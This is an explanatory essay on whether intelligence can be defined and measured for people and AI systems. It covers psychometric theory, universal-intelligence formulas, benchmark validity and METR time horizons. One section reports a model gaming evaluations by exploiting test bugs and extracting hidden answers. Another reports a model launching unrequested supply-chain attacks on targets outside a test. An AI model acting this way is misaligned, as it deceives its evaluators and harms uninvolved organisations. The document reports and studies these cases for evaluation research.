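Hanna anticipates this reply and says that ten aspects make no difference if they add up to a single number, because ranking is itself the eugenic project. "Eugenic" seems the wrong word for ranking software, as it is for building it, but her worry is reasonable if anyone applies the scale to people. A blind professor would lose all 10 points for visual processing, and it would be absurd to call her less generally intelligent for that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose scoring people, although they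 use an able-bodied, well-educated adult as the standard for 100 per cent.

The scientific objections to the theory are more serious than the biographical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also refer readers to published criticism of it. Gignac and Szodorai, who recommend the theory to AI researchers, say there is no consensus that *g* is even plausible. They cite research by Kevin McGrew that supports a network model, in which abilities are connected without any general factor. McGrew is a leading developer of the theory and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. The evidence for all of these models comes from studies of people.

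### Scripts, speed and school exams

Bender also argues that even a valid test of people needs validating again before anyone uses it on a machine. One of the working-memory tasks, for example, is to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it. A few lines of Python can do this, and Bender jokes that her script must therefore be "1% AGI".

A score of 1 per cent is defensible for a program that can do almost nothing, but adding such points together can be misleading. If an engineer bundled dozens of separate scripts into one program, it could score quite high but would be useless for any task she had not foreseen. This is hardly a problem when testing people, because someone who can hold a list in mind and rearrange it can use the same ability for other tasks.

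Speed is an even clearer case. Psychologists include it because quick people tend to do better on harder tests. For instance, the time someone needs to see which of two lines is longer correlates at about −0.5 with more complex abilities. But a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and cannot reason. Hanna calls the speed tests ableist, and Bender asks whether a system made of rocks and tides would fail to be AGI just because it took geological ages to answer. Such a slow system would be useless to a doctor in an emergency, but the speed score partly measures hardware, since the same model would score higher on faster chips.

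A different weakness is that the general-knowledge questions cover European, American, world and art history, which Bender noticed are subjects in the Advanced Placement exams taken by American high-school students. Top marks in the American history exam are enough to earn part of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. They also require checks for memorised answers, which partly addresses Hanna's complaint that study guides for these exams are widely available online.

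The deepest disagreement is over whether workarounds should count. A chatbot that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Bender replies that you might well give someone sources to test whether they read critically, and that this wouldn't hide anything. A reliable workaround should count if AGI means doing what an educated adult can do, but not if it means having the abilities that explain human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure both, and for the second they need evidence that those abilities exist in machines.

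### One definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai try to avoid this problem by defining intelligence, in both people and machines, as a maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. The definition allows people to achieve it through perception and cognition, and artificial systems through computational algorithms. To measure either kind of intelligence, a tester needs a task that is new to the test-taker, has the same instructions for everyone and has answers that experts agree on.

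*Achievement*, by contrast, is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice, and *expertise* is mastery of that field. The bar exam is an achievement test for people too, because candidates study for it. Passing it does not directly demonstrate the intelligence of a lawyer or a language model. Gignac and Szodorai apply the same reasoning to a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving blocks between pegs. The program had the help of built-in methods for organising the problem, whereas a person taking the test has to work out a strategy alone.

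The distinction changes how we read the AGI Scores. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which depend heavily on what a system has learned. It scored only 28 of the other 70, or 40 per cent. But 7 of those points were for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored none, which is evidence against treating everything language models do as trained achievement.

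But the distinction is less sharp than Gignac and Szodorai suggest. They use a vocabulary question as an example of a good intelligence-test item, although nobody can work out what "ambiguous" means without having come across the word. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory also counts acquired knowledge among the broad abilities. Chollet proposes that tests for AI exclude such knowledge and examine only how well a system acquires new skills. This is more consistent, but it leaves out part of the human theory. Novelty is also a matter of degree, and outsiders often can't tell how unfamiliar a problem is to a model because they don't know what its developers trained it on.

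More strangely, Gignac and Szodorai define AGI as shared variance, by analogy with *g*. They report two early studies that looked for a general factor among AI systems. Burnell and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. David Ilić compared 1,232 models on 22 tasks and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, far more than *g* does in people. Gignac and Szodorai treat these results as tentative evidence for AGI in their sense, but suggest that "artificial general achievement" may be a better name.

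Sühr and colleagues think such correlations could just reflect how much computing power and data developers used in training. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between his factor and the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), so size alone does not explain the factor, though size only partly determines how much computing power training takes. The factor would also look stronger than it is if many of the models were closely related. As Thomson showed for people, a strong general factor does not prove that a general ability underlies it.

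Oddly, a group of very limited programs could also show AGI under this definition, since researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. A single machine that could do everything a person can do would not show it, because a general factor is calculated from differences between individuals.

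## Can people and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Bender and Hanna object to ranking minds on a single scale because of what people have done with such rankings. Other critics object that there may be no such scale, a concern unrelated to race or eugenics. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the usual picture the *linear model*, which puts simple programs at the bottom, people somewhere in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They point out that some predictions of an "intelligence explosion" rely on this model, since a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs one quantity on its vertical axis.

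### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are an enormous number of both, and nobody has a neutral way to list them or decide how much each should count. They conclude that any overall score is partly invented. If one researcher's formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another researcher can write an equally plausible formula that gives a very different result.

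Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Most human plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair to call a language model unintelligent because it stopped working in a desert without a power source.

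The human standard has changed over time, too. Chess seemed a good test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. Some of these changes are unfair to machines, but people can have a good reason to change the standard. They once assumed that playing excellent chess required the ability to think about other things, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't.

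Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, as when image software confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such mistakes prove that the software is far less intelligent than we are, since optical illusions fool people too. They warn against inferring from one absurd mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has a wide range of human abilities. This is good advice, but a hospital still needs to know about a system's absurd mistakes before buying it.

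The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case nine years earlier in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, and says that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

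The argument against a single scale works better for animals and machines than for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, but people's scores on almost any set of mental tests correlate positively. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that how much information a single scale loses depends on how weak the correlations are. Researchers can therefore measure how much it loses for AI systems.

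### When the ranking depends on the weights

Suppose that three AI systems take tests of writing, mathematics and image recognition:

| System | Writing | Mathematics | Images | Average, equal weights | Average, images counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 81.3 |

A ranks above B if the three tests count equally, but the order reverses once the image test counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others. A publisher would probably prefer A and a company that sorts photographs would prefer B, and neither would be wrong. Deciding which system is more intelligent overall requires choosing how much weight to give each test, and the scores don't determine those weights.

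C, however, has the highest score on every test, so it ranks above both A and B under any positive weights. People with quite different values would have to agree that C ranks first if they accepted the tests.

That condition matters because a tester can change the ranking without changing the weights. Suppose the writing test has 100 questions, and the tester drops 20 that A answered correctly and B did not. A then scores 87.5 per cent on the remaining 80, and B scores 75 per cent. With equal weights, A now averages 62.5 and B averages 65.

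One system is less likely to beat another on every test as the number of tests grows. If two systems' scores on different tests are unrelated, the chance that one of them wins on every test is one in four with three tests and one in 512 with ten. Such wins are much more common if systems that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept at least one ranking that hardly depends on how abilities are weighted. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So the lack of a neutral scale prevents only those comparisons between people and machines in which each side is better at something that matters.

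For the same reason, Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine could meet this definition by winning in nearly every domain, as C does, without anyone adding up its scores. Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if we can say what such a machine would be like. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, also found his arguments unconvincing.

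The idea of an intelligence explosion does not require a single scale either. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. The feedback in his argument requires growth in only one ability, designing AI, which researchers can measure by itself. They would still have to show that improving this ability also improves others.

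Sometimes somebody has to choose the weights. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". If a system did much better than people at office work but much worse at nursing, the panel would have to decide how to weigh the value of each, and two equally honest panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same test results.

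### Are people general?

Two of the best-known AI researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is general. In late 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only imagine that they are general. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search through them.

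Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so with enough time, memory and data it could in principle learn anything computable. Because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, he found people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play.

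LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited. We think our intelligence is general, they say, because we don't notice the problems we can't solve. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

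Neither side's idea of generality helps much to rank minds. If generality means what a system could do in principle with unlimited time and memory, people have it, but it may not distinguish them from very simple machines. Someone with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could carry out any computer program, but so could a 1985 home computer with unlimited memory. If generality means the share of all possible problems that a system can solve, every person and every machine scores close to zero.

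Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the *no free lunch theorem*, according to which no learning method is best when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if each digit is 0 or 1, there are eight possible sequences of three digits. Any rule that predicts the third digit from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight, so no rule does better overall than always guessing 0.

But the problems people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. The sun rises every morning, and words follow grammatical rules. A method that looks for regularities can therefore beat random guessing on nearly every problem anyone has. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but few people are trying to build one.

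In everyday English, something can be general without being universal. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. People are general in this sense because they can learn thousands of jobs. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov could still have played well, but IBM's engineers would have had to reprogram Deep Blue. This comparison is evidence that human intelligence is general, although LeCun uses chess to argue that it isn't.

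Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and could also do useful things they can't. They would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks. This avoids treating human abilities as the limit, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

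The dispute between Hassabis and LeCun is partly about words, and they agree on more than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that both said at Davos in January 2026 that current large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. They differ more about how far the field has come. Later that year, Hassabis said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). LeCun suggested that current models were not intelligent at all, because he sees intelligence as what someone uses to solve new problems without prior training.

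### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid any human standard. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An *agent*, which can be a person, an animal or a program, takes actions, and an *environment* responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and gets a dollar if it is right. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but which actions earn reward depends on the environment.

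Their measure adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

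The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the chess environment but almost nothing elsewhere, so its universal intelligence would be very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. Although that program would play terrible chess, it could learn something in many environments.

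Legg and Hutter's formula contains no human test scores, but they do use IQ tests to justify its weights. They ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The correct answer is considered to be 10 because IQ tests are based on *Occam's razor*, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter therefore want agents to be rewarded, on average, for using it. Borrowing this assumption from IQ tests is harmless, since the number puzzle doesn't depend on comparing groups of people.

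*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the weights also mean that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex.

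A further choice is hidden in K. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs the program. Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game and a maze. In one language the coin game takes 2 bits to describe and the maze takes 5. Agent X expects a reward of 0.8 in the coin game and 0.2 in the maze, while agent Y expects the reverse:

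X: 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206

Y: 0.2/4 + 0.8/32 = 0.075

X looks almost three times as intelligent as Y, but the two agents would swap scores in a language that needs 5 bits for the coin game and 2 for the maze.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that any computable way of choosing actions, however foolish, can score as close to the maximum as you like if the weights are chosen to suit it. The proof gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as an agent departs from the chosen behaviour. Under suitable weights, even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, can score close to the minimum.

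Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". Their examples use deliberately awkward weights. More natural weights might give sensible rankings, but nobody has found a convincing way to decide which reference machine is natural. Legg and Hutter had replaced the choice of test questions with the choice of a programming language. An agent that earned more in every environment would still rank higher in any language, just as system C ranks first under any weights.

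The measure is also hard to apply, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter defined the measure and left building a test for later. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs. Goldfeder and colleagues object that strong performance in all computable environments is impossible with finite resources. That is a good objection to making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a scale can be useful even if no one reaches the top.

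### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it succeeds, whatever happens inside it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) objects to any criterion of intelligence that considers only behaviour, because two systems can behave the same way after learning in very different ways. If one pupil works out how to solve an equation after two examples and another needs two thousand, most teachers would say the first is quicker, even if both eventually get full marks.

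Chollet builds this difference into his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. *Priors* are whatever the system knew before it started, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task differs from what it has practised. In a simplified form:

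efficiency on one task = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs learn a new game to the same standard, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.2 units of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second starts with priors of 0.3 and needs 0.9 units, so its efficiency is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. They would get equal scores on a test of playing skill alone. Chollet's full formula averages such results over many tasks and over different ways of learning each one.

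Chollet leaves others to decide which tasks to include, how much each is worth and how much skill is enough. To compare a person with a machine, they also have to estimate what the person inherited through evolution, which is hard to express in the same units as a program's training data. To avoid part of this problem, Chollet recommends tasks that need only the basic ideas he thinks people are born with or acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. His comparison is therefore openly centred on human beings.

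A ranking can reverse depending only on whether a test measures how efficiently someone learns or what they can already do. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but the adult can do more. A language model trained on much of the web may resemble the adult, and might do well on a test of current ability but badly on one that divides its skill by its experience. Neither test is wrong, but a headline about "the most intelligent model" ought to specify the kind of test.

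### Do AI systems' scores go together?

A single number would lose little information about AI systems if those that did well on one test did well on all of them. The first studies found something close to this. Burnell and colleagues (2023) reported an average correlation of 0.56 between test scores across 29 language models, but thought three factors described the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

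In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, Greg Burnham found a similar pattern with newer benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The largest dimension was general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. They were relatively good at multi-step tasks that require software tools, and relatively weak at mathematics and images. A buyer who looked only at the general dimension would miss this difference.

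Epoch also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers rarely test all models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so a plain average would be misleading. A model that took only hard tests would look worse than one that took only easy tests. Epoch therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, with an equation that exam designers also use:

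expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should get about 73 per cent of the questions right, and a model with a capability of 130 about 27 per cent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, they should get about 95 and 73 per cent. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then appear on one scale, because other models' scores link the benchmarks.

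The zero point and units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch set them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores don't place the models relative to people, although they look like IQs, and they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The method assumes that one number per model is enough. It would also give A and B a single score each, and which of them scored higher would depend largely on how many of the benchmarks involved images. The index is a reasonable way to track overall progress on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job should test it on that job, or use a more specific measure such as the length of task it can complete.

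### What might produce the general factor

As Sühr and colleagues suspect, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) could account for much of the correlation. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score in mathematics and 10 to its score in translation. Each score also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 5. If the models' compute has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the correlation between the two skills is:

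10² / (10² + 5²) = 100/125 = 0.8

Yet among models trained with the same amount of compute, the correlation would be zero. Skill at mathematics would not help a model translate, and no general ability would be involved. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that within families of similar models, general performance rose steadily as compute multiplied. This fits the explanation, although more compute might also improve performance by producing a general ability.

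Psychologists deal with the same problem when they test children. In a group aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age. Testers therefore compare each child with others of the same age. Most studies of AI models mix small old models with large new ones, which is like testing children of all ages together. A fairer comparison with human *g* would use models of similar age and compute.

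Models may also do well or badly on the same tests because their developers trained them on much of the same text or adapted them from the same original model. Developers try to improve many benchmark scores at once, since customers and journalists compare those scores.

The size of the general factor also depends on which tests and systems researchers include. Most benchmarks consist of written questions, so a model that can't follow the instructions will do badly on all of them. If researchers added chess engines and weather-forecasting programs, the general factor would probably shrink, because those systems are excellent at one task and useless at most others.

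The correlations are still real. If models that write good code also tend to answer science questions well, a company can use a model's score on one task to predict its score on the other, even if the correlation comes from a pool of separate abilities, as in Thomson's model.

The factor is not human *g*, though. The two could have entirely different causes and involve different skills, so a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

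Epoch's index also provides no evidence about differences between human groups. It describes the scores of software, and people's genes, schools and ancestry don't cause the differences between programs. Someone can therefore accept the index and reject all of Brigham's ranking, and a critic of the index has to find a fault in it beyond those already found in Brigham's work.

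## Can AI capability and risk be assessed without the concept of intelligence?

Epoch calls what it measures "capabilities" rather than intelligence. Defenders of this kind of measurement say it answers the critique, because anyone who finds "intelligence" racist or meaningless can drop the word and look at the results. A tester who planted 50 errors in a contract can tell that a program found 46 of them without defining intelligence, but would need a definition to judge whether the program is as intelligent as a lawyer. Gebru and Torres advised building systems for defined tasks and testing them on those tasks, and testing a general system on defined tasks follows the second half of that advice.

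### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the *50% time horizon*, which METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The current set has 228 tasks, which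 take people up to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of them and relied on an expert's figure instead.

The AI system then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. How long the system takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to the results:

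probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log₂ t)))

Here t is the number of minutes people need for a task, a reflects the system's ability, and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, every doubling of a task's length has the same effect.

The last step is to find the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent, which happens when a = b × log₂ t. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.7, then log₂ t is 6 and the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. This system should complete about 89 per cent of tasks that take people 8 minutes and about 11 per cent of those that take eight and a half hours. Its *80% horizon* is only 16 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord draws attention to this gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An employer who needs reliable work should look at the shorter figure.

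According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time, though people often read it that way. The people METR timed started each task without any background on it, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code might have needed much less time. The 50 per cent success rate reflects differences between tasks as well as chance. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

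OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025, and METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, and later estimates are close to that.

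The results do not seem to depend much on which software tasks are used. When METR moved to a larger set in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error. But the strongest models have reached the limit of what the current tasks can measure. METR warns that the tasks can't reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours, because too few of them are that long.

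METR's choice of whom to time affects the horizons but not the trend. Most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so a critic might object that METR has again made one group the standard. If METR had timed people who took twice as long over every task, every horizon would be twice as long, but horizons would still take the same time to double. The comparison also doesn't rank the people, because their times are used only to measure how long the tasks are.

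### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed what the hidden tests would check.

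METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little METR could learn once it excluded the attempts that involved cheating. Many of those attempts were on long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under the usual rule Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

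The three figures differ because they depend on how the testers defined the task. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about hacking might count it as a success, because finding and exploiting a hole in a test environment takes skill. No theory of intelligence would settle which rule is right, but the case shows that defining a task requires a rule about permitted methods as well as a correct answer. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

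Without a usable horizon, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the legal right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

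### Cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI systems can attack computers. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models had outperformed the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. These tests need even less theory than METR's. A bank can learn whether a program could break into a network like its own by watching the program try to break into a copy.

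According to The Next Web, the institute reported in September 2026 on its tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests and ran the tests in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other organisations install. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

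These percentages depend on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that never launches such an attack may lack the skill, or it may be following its instructions. The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent therefore doesn't prove that Astra is better at hacking. Testing that would require telling both models to attack and comparing their success. The figure also doesn't give the odds that the version on sale would attack a real company, since that version has its filters on. Still, the result is important to someone deciding whether to give Astra access to a network, and testers could obtain it without assessing how intelligent Astra is.

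### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Most AI benchmarks do not closely resemble the work they are meant to represent. Their names, such as "reasoning" or "language understanding", describe constructs, and a test of a construct needs the same evidence of validity whether or not anyone calls that construct intelligence.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged almost half of these definitions to be contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and over a quarter relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. One common source of such questions is a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use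 numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work with harder ones.

Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose that one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78. The standard error of the difference, the usual measure of how much it could vary by chance, is about 5.6 points, so the first model's 4-point lead could easily be luck.

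The review is limited because it covered articles only up to 2024, and when two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately. But people who aren't hostile to AI also complain that benchmark designers leave their concepts vague. Bean and colleagues want better benchmarks, and they use "intelligence" as an example of something researchers can measure only through proxies.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, explain where the vagueness enters. They divide measurement into four levels, borrowed from political science:

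| Level | Example: mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by mathematical reasoning |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, such as reaching correct answers by valid steps |
| Measurement instrument | A set of problems and rules for marking the answers and steps |
| Measurement | A score of 83 per cent |

AI researchers, they argue, often jump from the first level to the third. One well-known mathematics benchmark was designed with "problem-solving abilities" in mind, and another with a view to how AI might contribute to mathematical research, yet results from both are reported as mathematical reasoning. Some scores also vary with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

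Writing down the second level would let people who can't read the marking code argue about the definition. For instance, a nurse could say what a test of "medical competence" leaves out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for something similar when they object to experts alone choosing the values in a definition of AGI.

Wallach and colleagues also judge measurements by their *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of measuring something. On this view, if IQ tests helped to justify sterilization, that counts against the validity of the tests as well as against the people who used them. Critics could use this idea to link the political claim to the scientific one. But it stretches the word "validity" a long way, since a thermometer is still accurate when a torturer uses it to keep a cell at freezing point. It seems clearer to keep the two claims apart.

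Replacing "intelligence" with narrower labels doesn't necessarily help. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. In part of the study, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, such as reasoning.

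One benchmark meant to detect social bias includes questions such as who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at logic. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias, yet companies often report it as their only evidence about bias.

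Desai and colleagues admit that they did not account for the general dimension that other studies have found in AI systems' scores, so reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct abilities that improve together. Some labels also matched distinct behaviours. Models that refuse dangerous requests most reliably also tend to refuse harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues could clearly tell the two habits apart. This may be because the researchers who designed the tests of excessive refusal had a specific failure in mind.

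### Faulty tests and different equipment

Even a test of ordinary work can be unreliable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software by running hidden tests on its fixes. OpenAI helped prepare the benchmark, and companies long used it to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

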